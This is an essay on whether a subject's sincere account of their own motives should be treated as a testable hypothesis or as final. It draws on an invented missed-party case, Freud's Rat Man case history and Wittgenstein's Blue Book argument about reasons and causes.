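# Whether to test or accept a subject's own account of its motives

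## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

When people say why they did something, a listener can treat the statement as a hypothesis that evidence may refute, or as a description that settles the matter if they are sincere. The best-known dispute over this choice concerns Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, who told patients that they had acted from motives they knew nothing about. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein admired Freud but thought Freud had misunderstood his own work. He thought Freud had redescribed what people did, not discovered what caused it. Psychologists have since run experiments in which they know what influenced a person's choice and the person does not. Researchers now ask similar questions about the explanations that language models give of their own outputs.

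### A missed party

This section uses an invented case to define its terms. Ana and Ben work in the same office, and both applied to run it. Ben got the job and gave a party on a Thursday evening. Ana stayed at home. When Paul, a colleague, asked her why, she answered, "Because I had a train at ten past six the next morning." She meant it, but Paul remembered that she had stayed past midnight at two other parties before trains just as early, and he suspected that she could not face watching people congratulate Ben.

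Ana's answer is a *self-account*, a subject's own statement of why she did something. The early train is her *reason*, a consideration that a person gives, or could give, for what they did. Paul suspects that Ana had a different *motive* for staying away, where a motive is what someone wanted, or what moved them, in acting. A *cause* is whatever brought the behaviour about, whether or not the person knows of it. Here the causes might include envy, a bad night's sleep or the rain. Philosophers disagree about whether a motive is a kind of cause, and these definitions leave that open.

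Paul's suspicion is a *hypothesis*, a claim that goes beyond what anyone has observed and that further evidence could refute. He noticed an absence and remembers two late nights, but he did not observe envy. If he learned that he had confused Ana with someone else at those parties, or that she had taken Ben out to celebrate the evening before, he would have to reconsider.

Suppose Ana adds, "I'm pleased for him." If she is sincere, that is an *avowal*, a first-person statement of a mental state made without inferring it from evidence about oneself. Paul has to judge from her face and behaviour whether she is pleased, but Ana does not. People normally give avowals a special standing, called first-person authority, and philosophers have several rival theories of where it comes from. This authority seems to extend to reasons too. According to *Reasons for action* (Wiland, 2015), someone who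 acts for a reason typically knows that reason in a distinctively first-personal way.

Whether "because I had a train" is an avowal is harder to say, since it links a consideration to an act and does more than state how Ana feels. Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, argues that the word "because" has two uses. In its explanatory use it works on an alleged fact, as when someone says that the road is wet because it rained. In its reason-giving use, the speaker expresses her reason and does not describe it. On that account Ana's "because" belongs with "I'm pleased for him". A listener who thinks that "because" always claims that one thing produced another will hear a hypothesis in it, although a hypothesis that Ana has formed about herself. (Freitag goes on to conclude that reasons are mental states, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016)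 is now a minority view. One can use the distinction without following him that far.)

### What it would be to accept her account

Paul might reply, "Fair enough." He could mean that he accepts Ana's account as sincere, and no longer suspects her of covering something up. He could mean that he accepts it as true, and believes that the train really did keep her at home. Or he could mean that he accepts it as final, so that nothing anyone later finds out could overrule it as long as she means what she says.

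Paul can accept that Ana's account is sincere without accepting that it is true or final. He may be quite sure she isn't lying and still think that envy kept her at home without her noticing. He can also accept the account as true without treating it as final. Suppose he asks around, finds that he had misremembered the two late nights, and comes to believe her. A new fact could still change his mind, as it could about the timetable.

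Someone who treats sincere self-accounts as final can still use evidence to judge whether Ana is sincere. This makes the disagreement easy to miss. Two people can both find the same late nights relevant, one as evidence about what moved Ana and the other only as evidence that she may not be telling the truth as she sees it. The disagreement becomes clear once both are convinced she is honest, because only the first still sees a need to investigate what moved her.

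There is old evidence that honest people may not know what caused their behaviour. Syrigos, in *Wittgenstein on Freud's Interpretation of Dreams*, describes experiments by Hippolyte Bernheim, a French physician whom Freud cited in his early work. Bernheim's subjects carried out instructions they had received under hypnosis. When asked later about their motives, they could not recall the instructions and were puzzled by their own behaviour. The experiments are weaker evidence that a sincerely stated reason can be false, because in Syrigos's account the subjects, unlike Ana, had no explanation to give.

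Checking her explanation also takes more than checking the timetable. There was a train at ten past six, she had a ticket for it, and catching it was a sensible reason for an early night. All of that can be true even if the train was not her reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who vacuums early in the morning, knowing that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may act for both reasons, or she may believe she has both but act on only one. Confirming that she was busy later in the day would not show which reasons she acted on. The American philosopher Donald Davidson used cases like this in an influential argument that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do.

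### Three questions in "why did you do it?"

Part of the difficulty is that "Why did you do it?" can be a question about what the person was aiming at, what caused the act, or what would justify it, and a good answer to one of these may not answer another.

Philosophers draw roughly the same distinctions when they speak of motivating, explanatory and normative reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Othello's motivating reason is her infidelity, which never happened. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she was unfaithful. No normative reason justifies the killing, since she is faithful and infidelity would hardly justify murder anyway. On this usage, Othello's jealousy is not his reason. Emotions, desires and goals are part of what moved him, but the word "reason"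 is kept for the consideration in the light of which he acted.

The match with the three everyday questions is loose in places. A person's aim differs from the consideration she acts on. Ana's aim was a night's sleep, and her consideration was the train. Explaining an act also may not always mean giving its cause, though philosophers dispute this. But the distinction between justifying and motivating carries over directly, and it matters a good deal for anyone listening to self-accounts. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt minister may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she cites obesity when journalists ask, she gives a good justification for the tax, but they learn very little from it about why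 she acted. Likewise, the train would have been a good reason for Ana to stay at home, whatever actually kept her there.

An act can have causes that are not reasons the person acted on. *Stage Setting* gives the examples of traffic, which can explain why someone is late although nobody bases their lateness on it, and implicit bias. Few people would accept that their own prejudices are reasons for which they act, yet those prejudices may be part of the explanation. People also do things on a whim, like growing a beard for no reason. "No reason" is then a correct answer about their aims, but it leaves open what caused the act.

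So some disagreements about motives are only apparent. Paul can think that a bias Ana has never noticed made the party seem less attractive, and still agree with everything she says about what she was aiming at. But if he thinks she stayed away *in order to* avoid seeing Ben's success, his account of her aim competes with hers, and distinguishing the questions won't resolve the disagreement.

### Freud's vocabulary

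Ana might admit to envy by the weekend, but Freud dealt with motives that a patient could not find by introspection. He was a Viennese physician (1856–1939) who began by treating hysteria with his older colleague Josef Breuer. *Two Types of Philosophical Therapy* (Spiegel, 2026) summarises the view in their *Studies on Hysteria* (1895) that many neuroses originate in a traumatic event the patient has forgotten, and that recalling the event gradually, in a controlled setting, can cure them. Freud took the words "symptom", "diagnosis" and "treatment" from medicine and regarded himself as a natural scientist.

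His theory grew considerably after that, but a few terms are enough to follow the argument. The *unconscious* consists of wishes, thoughts and memories that a person cannot bring to mind at will but that still affect what the person does. *Repression* is the process that keeps them out of consciousness. In *free association*, the patient says whatever comes to mind, however trivial or embarrassing, and the analyst listens for connections. Patients often fall silent, change the subject or object; Freud called this opposition *resistance* and took it as a sign that repressed material was near. *Transference* is the patient's redirection onto the analyst of feelings that first concerned someone else, often a parent. An *interpretation* is the analyst's statement of what a patient's thought, symptom or act means or expresses. Freud gave newcomers a short history of the method in *Über Psychoanalyse*,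 five lectures he delivered at Clark University in Massachusetts in September 1909. That year he also published the case of the Rat Man, a patient with obsessional fears.

Freud distinguished a dream's manifest content, which the dreamer experiences, from its latent content, the hidden thoughts that analysis is meant to recover. For example, Syrigos reports that Freud interpreted his own dream about a patient, Irma, as satisfying several of his wishes, including the wishes to be a good doctor and to bear no responsibility for her continuing pains. Freud was both dreamer and interpreter, so there was nobody to contradict him.

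If Ana denies that she was envious, Paul should probably count the denial against his hypothesis, at least a little. But an analyst who expects resistance can already explain the denial, so needs a further argument before counting a "no" either way. A "yes" is hard to weigh for a different reason. In a passage that Spiegel quotes, Freud wrote that symptoms vanish when the patient knows their sense, but that the doctor achieves nothing by simply telling the patient, because the knowledge must rest on an internal change in the patient. The treatment therefore tries to produce the patient's agreement, and it is a separate question whether that agreement is also evidence that the interpretation is true.

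### Wittgenstein as a reader of Freud

Wittgenstein (1889–1951) grew up in one of Vienna's richest families and later taught philosophy at Cambridge. In the 1940s he called himself a "disciple" and "follower" of Freud, though he remained sharply critical of him (Sass 1998, *Surface and Depth*). He was interested in the subject before he read Freud. Before the First World War he had himself hypnotised to see whether he could solve problems in logic in a trance, but according to Syrigos the experiment failed completely.

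Nobody knows exactly when Wittgenstein first read Freud. Spiegel argues for 1919, after Wittgenstein had finished his first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, and before it was published in 1921. The evidence is indirect. Wittgenstein's student Rush Rhees recalled him saying that he had not read Freud before the war and did so some years later. His notebooks from before 1919 don't mention Freud, and the library he passed on to Bertrand Russell contained no psychoanalytic books. A later writer, John Hayes, states the 1919 date as fact without citing a source, and adds that Wittgenstein asked his sister Margaret to consult Freud about the symbolism in a painting. This is somewhat at odds with Spiegel's article, which says Margaret first met Freud in the early 1930s. Sass, who mentions that Freud analysed her, says only that Wittgenstein apparently did not read Freud before 1920. It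 seems safe to say that he first read Freud shortly after the war, and the exact year does not affect the argument.

The effect is better documented. Kroß relates in *Wittgenstein liest Freud* that in 1942 Wittgenstein told Rhees he had sat up in astonishment at finding someone who had something to say. In October 1930 he had already placed himself in the company of Freud, the architect Adolf Loos and the historian Oswald Spengler. *Through the Psychoanalytoscope*, a review in the *London Review of Books*, points out that he also called psychoanalysis "a foul and dangerous practice".

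In a passage quoted in Auerbach's *Wittgenstein on Freud*, Wittgenstein complains that Freud constantly claims to be scientific but offers speculation, "something prior even to the formation of an hypothesis". On this view, Freud's claims had not reached the point where they could turn out false. By Sass's account, though, Wittgenstein acknowledged that some of them may generate refutable predictions. Harcourt, in *Why Wittgenstein called himself a follower of Freud*, tries to reconcile Wittgenstein's praise with his attack by arguing that he was sceptical about Freud's philosophical understanding of his own theories, above all the theory of the unconscious.

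Most of these remarks survive in notes that other people took, so the wording may not be exact. A conversational aside recorded this way is a poor basis for an argument that depends on the difference between "reason", "motive" and "cause". The main source, Wittgenstein's *Lectures & conversations on aesthetics, psychology and religious belief* (1966), consists of notes by three students who attended his lectures in 1938, together with Rhees's notes of conversations about Freud. The philosopher G. E. Moore filled six notebooks at earlier lectures and stopped attending in May 1933. Alice Ambrose and Margaret Macdonald took notes between 1932 and 1935, and Ambrose's edition of them was published in 1979.

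Two other texts are firmer evidence because the wording is Wittgenstein's own. *The Analogy between Psychoanalysis and Wittgenstein's Later Philosophical Methods* (Muench, 1993) quotes a remark from the *Big Typescript*, a long manuscript, that one can convict another person of a mistake only if that person acknowledges the proposed wording as the correct expression of his feeling. Wittgenstein adds in brackets, "Psychoanalysis." This comes close to treating the subject's acceptance as final, although the remark is about philosophical confusion, not about why anyone acted. The second text is the *Blue Book*, which contains his argument that a stated reason is not a hypothesis. He began dictating it to a small group of students in the academic year after Moore left, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Moore's lecture notes.

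## The Rat Man: what the patient said and what Freud inferred

Ernst Lanzer, a 29-year-old law graduate, consulted Freud in Vienna on 1 October 1907. Two years later Freud published an account of the treatment as *Notes upon a Case of Obsessional Neurosis*. He left out Lanzer's name, and readers have since called the patient the Rat Man. Künstlicher writes in *The Case of the Rat Man* that this case history is the only one of Freud's for which his working notes survive.

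Freud repeatedly records what Lanzer said about his own thoughts and actions, then explains why he himself believes something else. The reader can see where the two accounts differ. But Freud wrote both, so Lanzer's account is only as reliable as Freud's reporting of it.

### The captain's story and the debt

Lanzer said that he had suffered from obsessions since childhood and that they had become much worse in the previous four years. Above all, he feared that something terrible would happen to two people he loved, his father and a woman whom Freud calls only his lady. He had sudden impulses, for example to cut his throat with a razor. He also forbade himself various things, some quite trivial. *'Notes Upon a Case of Obsessional Neurosis' (Rat Man)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, connects these prohibitions with his procrastination. Freud was astonished to learn that the father had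 died several years earlier. Lanzer knew this, but his fears for his father extended to the next world.

In one of the first sessions the patient described what had brought him to Freud. That August he had been on army manoeuvres as a reserve officer. He lost his pince-nez during a halt and, rather than hold up the march to look for them, telegraphed his optician in Vienna for another pair. At the same halt he sat next to a captain whom he rather dreaded, because in the officers' mess the man had defended corporal punishment. The captain began to tell him about a punishment from somewhere in the East that he had read about.

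Here Lanzer got up from the sofa and begged Freud to spare him the details. Freud answered that he could not excuse anyone from the rule of saying everything, but would help by guessing. In the story they pieced together, the torturer turned a pot of rats upside down on the prisoner's buttocks, and the rats bored their way in. Freud supplied the words "into his anus". He thought that Lanzer's face, as he spoke, expressed "horror at pleasure of his own of which he himself was unaware".

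Lanzer reported no pleasure. He said that while the captain was talking, the idea had flashed through his mind that this was happening to someone dear to him. When Freud questioned him, he said he had thought of his lady and then, with more difficulty, that he had also thought of his father. He said that he was not inflicting the punishment himself and that such thoughts were foreign and repugnant to him.

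The new pince-nez arrived by post, with charges of 3.80 kronen. The captain handed him the packet and told him that a Lieutenant A. had paid and that he must pay A. back. At once Lanzer thought that he must not return the money, or the rat punishment would befall his father and his lady. To counter this thought, he vowed, half aloud, that he *must* pay the 3.80 kronen back to Lieutenant A. But when he tried, A. said that he hadn't paid anything and that Lieutenant B. was in charge of the post. To keep the vow to the letter, Lanzer planned to take both lieutenants to the post office, where A. would give 3.80 kronen to the young lady at the counter, she would pass the money to B., and Lanzer would then repay A.

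### The thought of his father's death

Freud had a reason to suspect that Lanzer was hostile towards his father before Lanzer told him anything that looked hostile. On the night his father died, Lanzer had lain down to rest for an hour and so was not at the bedside. About eighteen months later he began to reproach himself for this so severely that he considered himself a criminal. Freud said that this guilt, which most people would consider too great for the offence, was justified but belonged to another thought that Lanzer did not know about, and had merely become attached to the missed deathbed.

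Lanzer then recalled that at twelve he had been in love with a friend's little sister, who did not show him as much affection as he wanted. It occurred to him that she would be kinder if some misfortune happened to him, and his father's death came to mind as an example. He rejected the idea immediately. He told Freud that it could not have been a wish and was only a "train of thought".

Freud asked Lanzer why he had rejected the thought so energetically if it was not a wish. Lanzer said he had rejected it because it was about his father dying. This is a fair answer, since a loving son may recoil from the thought of his father's death whether or not he has ever wanted it. Freud replied that Lanzer was treating the mere words as treason, as if threatening anyone who called the emperor an ass were as criminal as calling him one. He also pointed out that the same idea could appear in a sentence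 nobody would need to reject, such as "If my father dies, I shall kill myself upon his grave." He thought this showed that the content alone could not explain the recoil. Lanzer was shaken but did not concede that the thought was a wish.

Freud said the idea of his father's death must have an earlier history, and Lanzer described two later occurrences. Six months before his father died, Lanzer was already in love with his lady but too poor to marry her, and he thought his father's death might make him rich enough. To fight off this thought, he wished that his father would leave him nothing. The day before his father died, he thought he might be about to lose what he loved most, and then that losing someone else would hurt him even more. These thoughts astonished him, because he was certain he had never desired his father's death, only feared it.

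Freud then told Lanzer that, according to psychoanalytic theory, every fear corresponds to a former wish that the person has since repressed, so they had to believe the exact opposite of what Lanzer had just asserted. This rule let Freud move directly from Lanzer's sincere statement that he had feared his father's death to the conclusion that he had once wished for it. Freud added that the unconscious must be the precise contrary of the conscious. He drew both principles from his earlier work, not from anything Lanzer had told him.

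Lanzer was agitated and incredulous. He said he had loved his father more than anyone and would have given up all his own happiness to save him. Freud answered that repressed hatred required such intense love. He argued that people can easily feel a mild liking and a mild dislike for the same person, as an official might find his chief a pleasant superior but a quibbling lawyer. When they love someone deeply, they want the feeling to be unmixed, so the hostile part cannot stay conscious. On this view, Lanzer's account of his love was true, but it did not show that he had never wished his father dead.

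Freud still had to find a source for the hatred. Lanzer mentioned, apparently in passing, that his sensual desires had been much stronger in childhood than at puberty. Freud inferred from this that Lanzer, probably before the age of six, had felt that his father was interfering with those desires and had wished him out of the way. Lanzer remembered no such wish, and Freud himself called this step a construction. Later in the treatment Lanzer reported a memory that was easier to use as evidence. When he first had sexual intercourse, some years after his father's death, an idea had sprung into his mind: "This is glorious! One might murder one's father for this!"

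Lanzer conceded during the early discussion that Freud's account sounded plausible, but he was not convinced, and Freud did not expect him to be. Freud explained in a footnote that such discussions serve to bring up new material for the patient to work through.

### The stone in the road

The next disagreement concerns something Lanzer did at a summer resort where he and his lady were both staying. On the day she was to leave, he knocked his foot against a stone in the road. He felt obliged to move it to the side, because her carriage would pass that way in a few hours and the stone might cause an accident. A few minutes later he thought this was absurd, and then felt obliged to go back and put the stone in the middle of the road again.

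He said that he moved the stone to protect her and put it back because he saw that the precaution was silly. The second reason is less satisfactory, because a man who decides that a precaution was needless can simply walk on without undoing it.

Freud thought that Lanzer both loved and hated the woman, and acted on each feeling in turn. In his view, Lanzer moved the stone to protect her, then put it back to undo that act of love, so that her carriage might hit it and she might be hurt. Freud's main evidence was that Lanzer felt *obliged* to put the stone back. Freud reasoned that he would not have felt this if he had merely been criticising a symptom, and so counted the return of the stone as part of the symptom, driven by a motive opposite to the first.

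Freud had supporting evidence from the same weeks. Before the holidays Lanzer had taken something the lady said as a wish to disown him in front of other people, which made him very unhappy. At the resort she convinced him that she had been trying to save him from ridicule. Freud reasoned that Lanzer must have felt hostile to her until then, and that his exaggerated care for her safety expressed remorse. Lanzer's other thoughts about her were mixed as well. He admitted to a fantasy in which he became rich, married someone else and took his wife to call on the lady in order to hurt her. Once, when the lady was seriously ill, he found himself wishing she would lie there for ever. He said he had wanted her permanently ill only to be free of the fear that she would have one attack after another. When he prayed, a "not" tended to slip into sentences like "May God protect him", and his prayers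 eventually took up to an hour and a half.

Freud also generalised from other patients. He wrote that acts in two stages, the second cancelling the first, are typical of obsessional neurosis, and that in his experience the opposed impulses had always turned out to be love and hate. According to Freud, the patient consciously misunderstands such an act and gives secondary motives for it, or "rationalizes" it, a term he took from Ernest Jones.

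Jones was a young British doctor who had read a short paper, "Rationalization in Everyday Life", at the first psychoanalytic congress in Salzburg in the spring of 1908. He argued that people feel a need to give a reasonable account of their acts and opinions, and that when they do not recognise the real motive they invent a plausible one. Freud wrote in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929) that the paper had given psychoanalysis "a valuable concept and an indispensable term".

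A rationalization differs from a lie in that the speaker believes it. If Paul is right about Ana, her explanation about the early train is a rationalization, even though the timetable confirms the train. Freud interprets Lanzer's thought that the precaution was absurd in the same way. It was absurd to worry about the stone, and Lanzer really did think so, but Freud denies that this was why he went back to the middle of the road.

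### Getting up from the sofa

So far Freud has supplied the rival explanation and Lanzer has resisted it. Later in the treatment, Lanzer himself changed one of his explanations.

The patient had begun to insult Freud and Freud's family in filthy terms in his dreams, fantasies and associations, though he treated Freud with the greatest respect. Repeating the insults aloud made him wretched, and he asked how Freud could put up with such treatment from a good-for-nothing like him. He would get up from the sofa and walk about the room while he talked. At first he attributed this to delicacy of feeling, saying he could not bring himself to say such horrible things while lying there so comfortably.

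The patient soon found what Freud calls a more cogent explanation, which was that he was keeping away from Freud because he was afraid Freud would beat him.

Freud had good reason to prefer the second account, if he described the behaviour accurately. When Lanzer did stay on the sofa, he buried his head in his hands, covered his face with his arm, or jumped up and rushed away with his features distorted. Someone embarrassed by his own comfort has no need to shield his face. Lanzer also recalled that his father had a violent temper and sometimes did not know when to stop. Freud had already suggested that the father once punished Lanzer severely when he was a small child, and he saw the scenes in the consulting room as transference, with himself in the father's place.

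Lanzer's first explanation may have been partly true. He could have felt that it was indecent to insult his doctor from a comfortable sofa and also been afraid of him. Freud does not say whether he thought the delicacy was imaginary or only less important than the fear, and he does not ask whether the fear was Lanzer's reason for getting up or some other kind of cause. He does say that through these scenes Lanzer gradually gained the conviction he had lacked in the earlier discussions about his father.

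### The journey and the young lady at the post office

Freud writes that the treatment had now reached its turning point and that Lanzer disclosed much that he had held back, some of it about the 3.80 kronen.

Lanzer never carried out his scheme with the two lieutenants. On the day he left the manoeuvres, he meant to visit A., whose village was about an hour's drive from the railway station, and take him on a three-hour train journey to the post office. He argued with himself about whether it was more cowardly to keep the vow or to break it. When a porter asked whether he wanted the ten o'clock train, he said yes and left for Vienna. He felt relieved and booked lunch in the restaurant car. At the first stop he realised that he could still get out and go back for A., but he stayed on the train, only because he had booked lunch. He put off the decision from station to station until he reached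 Vienna, where he planned to consult a friend and catch the night train back. The friend calmed him down, and the next morning they posted the money to the post office together.

That last detail made Freud suspicious. If Lanzer sent the money to the post office, he must have known that he owed it to neither lieutenant. Lanzer now remembered that he had known this before he made the vow. A few hours before the captain gave him the packet, another captain had told him about the young lady at the post office. When the packet arrived for Lanzer, whom she did not know, she had asked this other captain about him, decided that she could trust Lanzer, and paid the charges herself. Lanzer had left out both the other captain and the young lady when he first told the story.

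The patient said he felt drawn back because he had to find Lieutenant A. and keep his vow. Freud says the real attraction was the young lady, and that A. stood in for her.

The case for this rests on several facts Lanzer supplied. The innkeeper in the village where the post office stood had a pretty daughter who had encouraged him, and he had thought of returning after the manoeuvres to pursue her. The flattering remark at the post office gave her a rival. According to a family story Lanzer knew, his father had been attached to a butcher's pretty but penniless daughter before he married Lanzer's mother, who came from a wealthy family. In Freud's view, the son, like his father, could hesitate between two women. The two lieutenants reproduced this hesitation, and Lanzer's scheme for moving 3.80 kronen between them always brought him back to the post office.

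Lieutenant A. was a suitable stand-in because he had lived in that village and run the military post there. He had only just handed the job to B. and moved elsewhere, which explains the captain's mistake. (This was so hard to follow in the original account that Freud later added the explanation in a note, with a map his English translators had drawn.)

In the published case, Lanzer says that he thought of going back for the innkeeper's daughter, but he never says that he wanted to go back for the young lady at the post office. Freud inferred that from what Lanzer said about the innkeeper's daughter, and he also inferred the link between the two women and the two lieutenants.

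### From *Ratten* to *heiraten*

The journey explains why the debt troubled Lanzer, but not why the captain's story about rats affected him so strongly. Freud found the connection in a series of meanings Lanzer had attached to the word *Ratten*, German for "rats". Freud admits his account of them is very incomplete. Some of the links come from Lanzer's own associations and some from Freud's theory.

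Lanzer himself linked rats with money. He responded to the word *Ratten* ("rats") with *Raten* ("instalments"). He had also invented what Freud calls a rat currency. On hearing the fee for an hour's treatment, he had said to himself "So many florins, so many rats", although he told Freud this only six months later. To explain the link, Freud proposed that the captain's story had stirred up Lanzer's anal erotism, the childhood pleasure in the anal region that Freud connected with an adult interest in money. Freud thought irritation from intestinal worms had kept this erotism alive for years.

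The second word was *Spielratte*, literally a "play-rat", a colloquial term for a gambler. Lanzer said that his father, as a non-commissioned officer, had once lost at cards a small sum of army money in his charge, and that a comrade had rescued him with a loan. When his father was later well off, he tried to find the comrade to repay him but could not trace him. Lanzer did not know whether his father had ever repaid the loan. Freud mentions the word in an aside and does not say whether he or Lanzer used it first. Freud himself inferred that the captain's order to pay back Lieutenant A. sounded like an allusion to the father's unpaid debt, and that it touched on criticisms of his father that Lanzer had not admitted to himself.

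Freud then extended the meaning of rats from money to sex. Lanzer knew that rats carry disease, and Freud took them to represent Lanzer's fear of syphilis and his doubts about his father's life in the army. Freud reasoned that a rat could also represent a penis, since the penis can carry syphilis too. He adds that a child's penis resembles a worm, and that Lanzer had once had worms in his anus, the place where the rats bored in the captain's story. Lanzer had told Freud about the worms and that he knew rats carry disease, but Freud doesn't report him saying that a rat meant a penis.

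*Heiraten*, "to marry", sounds partly like *Ratten*, "rats". Freud calls it a screen association, behind which all this material had entered Lanzer's talk about rats. The link fits Lanzer's circumstances. After his father's death, his mother had told him of a plan for him to marry into a wealthy branch of her family, and he had to choose between this match and the woman he loved, who was poor. Freud thought this conflict had brought on the illness. But Freud does not say in the published case whether Lanzer offered *heiraten* as an association or he himself heard it in what Lanzer said.

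Even with all these links, Freud writes, the obsession remained obscure until the Rat-Wife came up in the analysis. She is a character in Ibsen's play *Little Eyolf* who lures rats into the water, and a child follows her and drowns. Freud compared her with the Pied Piper and concluded that rats could also mean children. Again, Freud does not say who mentioned her first. Lanzer did provide some related memories. He had once seen an animal run across his father's grave and assumed it was a rat that had been feeding on the corpse, though Freud thought it was probably a weasel. He had often pitied rats when people killed them, and he had bitten someone himself as a small boy. He also now told Freud that his lady could not have children, because surgeons had removed both her ovaries. He was very fond of children, and her infertility was the main reason he had hesitated to marry her.

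Freud used this to reconstruct the moment when the captain asked for the money. Lanzer already knew that the captain was wrong about A., and he might have thought of a mocking reply, such as "Yes! You bet I'll pay him back the money!" Freud suggests that he instead thought something like a promise to pay A. back as surely as his father or his lady could have children. His father was dead and his lady was infertile, so the promise insulted them both. He punished himself for the insult by vowing to do exactly what the captain had asked, despite knowing of the mistake.

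No part of that mocking promise comes from Lanzer's testimony. Freud introduces it as "some such answer as". He reached it using two theories he attributed to children, that babies are born through the anus and that men can have them as well as women. He also used a rule from dream interpretation, that going into the body can represent coming out of it, which let him read rats entering a man as children leaving him. Freud reports that the obsession with rats disappeared once they had reached this solution.

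### Why a sincere denial did not settle the matter

Freud found Lanzer clear-headed and shrewd, and relied on Lanzer's memory for almost everything except his motives. When Freud rejected what Lanzer said about his father, he thought Lanzer was sincere but mistaken. To do so, he had to assume that people can have wishes they are unable to acknowledge.

In a footnote to the case, Freud explains how a patient with an obsessional neurosis can both know and not know about the events behind it. He may remember them perfectly well without recognising their importance. Freud compares him to the waiters at Schopenhauer's usual restaurant in Frankfurt, who knew the philosopher when hardly anyone else did, but not in the sense in which people now speak of knowing Schopenhauer.

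Lanzer could remember his father's gambling and the young lady at the post office when the subject came up, so Freud need only assume that he had overlooked them. The wish for his father's death needs a stronger assumption, because Lanzer considered it and rejected it with horror. Freud has to suppose that a motive can cause a person to deny having it. On Freud's account, Lanzer repressed his hostility because it conflicted with his love, and the repression left him sincerely convinced that he had never felt it. A man with no such hostility would presumably be just as convinced.

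For the Rat Man case, Freud needs to claim only that a denial *can* arise in this way. In his earlier case history of a patient he called Dora (1905), he had made the stronger claim that a patient's first "No" to a repressed thought shows only that the thought is repressed and how severely. If that holds generally, an analyst can learn about the repression from a denial, but never that the interpretation was wrong.

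Lanzer came close to giving an argument for the weaker claim himself. At the session after their discussion of the wish, he still could not believe that he had ever wanted his father dead. He then told Freud about an act that he clearly remembered but could hardly recognise as his own, and quoted Nietzsche's saying that when pride denies what memory reports, memory eventually gives way. As a boy he had loaded a toy gun with its ramrod, told his younger brother to look up the barrel, and pulled the trigger. His brother was unhurt, but Lanzer said that he had meant to hurt him very much. Freud argued that if Lanzer could remember doing something so foreign to him, he could not rule out having felt something similar towards his father at an age he had forgotten. Lanzer replied by telling him about the fantasy of revenge on his lady.

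## Why Wittgenstein says a stated reason is not a hypothesis

Freud thought Lanzer could be sincere about his own motives and still be wrong. Wittgenstein's argument in the *Blue Book* seems to rule this out, at least for reasons. He says that when people state their own reasons, they are not putting forward a hypothesis. His main example is someone painting a patch of colour.

### Painting a red patch

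A teacher points to a piece of paper and says, "This colour I call 'red'." Later he tells a pupil to paint a red patch and asks him why he chose that particular colour. The pupil points to the sample and says that its colour was called red and that the patch has the same colour. The pupil has given a reason, which Wittgenstein describes as showing a way that leads to the action.

When he heard the word "red", the pupil may have picked up the sample and copied its colour. If so, the reason he gives the teacher describes how he actually arrived at the patch. But he may have painted the patch automatically, or from a memory image, and not thought of the sample until the teacher asked. He can still point to it and show that the colours match. Wittgenstein calls this a justification *post hoc*, or after the fact. The pupil describes a way of reaching the patch that follows accepted rules, but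 he did not take it.

If the teacher keeps asking why, the pupil will run out of reasons. He may then say that he saw the sample while the teacher said "red", and that this colour has come to mind ever since when he hears the word. Wittgenstein says that the pupil has now given a cause. He has explained how he came to react to the word as he does, but has not justified choosing the colour. Wittgenstein thinks people slip from reasons to causes because they use "why" to ask for both. They may also assume that every reason must have another behind it. Queloz (2016), in *Wittgenstein on the Chain of Reasons*, cites Wittgenstein's comparison of the chain to a road on which someone can always build another house, though at any moment there is a last one.

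Ana could make the same mistake. She stayed at home because she had an early train, and that mattered because she feels dreadful after five hours' sleep. If Paul asks why she needs so much sleep and she answers, "Because everyone in my family does," she is guessing at a cause, and a doctor might know better. So even someone who accepts Wittgenstein's argument should not exempt a person's whole account of herself from testing, because some of it may be a hypothesis.

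### Telling the way one went from a later justification

The pupil can use the same words whether he copied the sample or only noticed the match afterwards. Someone who watched him paint could tell which he did, at least if he had to pick up the sample to copy it. Wittgenstein gives a similar example from arithmetic, in which someone writes 1, 4, 9, 16 under 1, 2, 3, 4. These answers fit the rule of squaring, but they also fit many other rules, so they don't show which rule he used, if any. If he first wrote the rule in algebra and worked from it, the rule was part of what he did, and anyone can see it on the paper.

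Most people don't write anything down when they decide whether to go to a party, so Ana has only her memory to consult. She may remember looking at the clock on Thursday and thinking about the train, or she may realise that she simply went home and that the train only occurred to her when Paul asked. If she can't remember either way, she knows no better than Paul which kind of answer she gave.

Queloz quotes a remark from Wittgenstein's 1938 lectures about someone who remembers the answer to a question and, when asked why he gives it, describes a process he never went through. On Queloz's reading, a person who gives a reason shows how one can arrive at the act by steps that others accept, whether or not she took them herself. But a string of random thoughts is not a reason for an act, even if she had them beforehand.

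A later justification can be good without telling the listener what moved the speaker, as with the corrupt minister's remark about obesity, and someone who rationalizes can give one sincerely. This doesn't matter when the pupil later justifies painting the patch red, because nobody suspects him of having another motive, but Paul does suspect Ana of having one. Wittgenstein's claim is true of later justifications, but to answer Paul it must also hold when Ana says that the train is what she actually went by.

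### Conjecturing a cause and knowing a reason

For Wittgenstein, a claim about what caused an act is a hypothesis. It is well founded if a number of experiences agree in showing that the act regularly follows certain conditions. If Ana kept a diary for a year and found that she turns down invitations after a bad night's sleep, she would have grounds for thinking that tiredness had something to do with Thursday. But she needs no diary to say that her reason was the train. Wittgenstein writes that "no number of agreeing experiences is necessary" to know one's reason.

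Wittgenstein says much the same about motives. In his view, we can only conjecture the cause of an act, but we know the motive. He calls this a *grammatical* statement, meaning that it concerns how we use the words "cause" and "motive", not how much people know. (His "grammar" includes any rule for using a word.) *Two Orders of Things* (Queloz, 2017) explains this with a passage from the *Big Typescript*, in which Wittgenstein compares it with the statement that we can't get to the end of the numbers however far we count. That statement means that it makes no sense to talk of an end, not that everyone who has tried to reach it has given up.

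Wittgenstein thinks people who overlook this mistake motives for a special kind of cause. They ask "why?" about both causes and motives, and they notice that they know their motives without having to conjecture. They conclude that a motive is a cause of which they are immediately aware, a cause "seen from the inside". If they were right, Ana and Paul would be investigating the same thing, but Paul would have to work from what he remembers of other parties, while Ana could look directly at whatever kept her at home.

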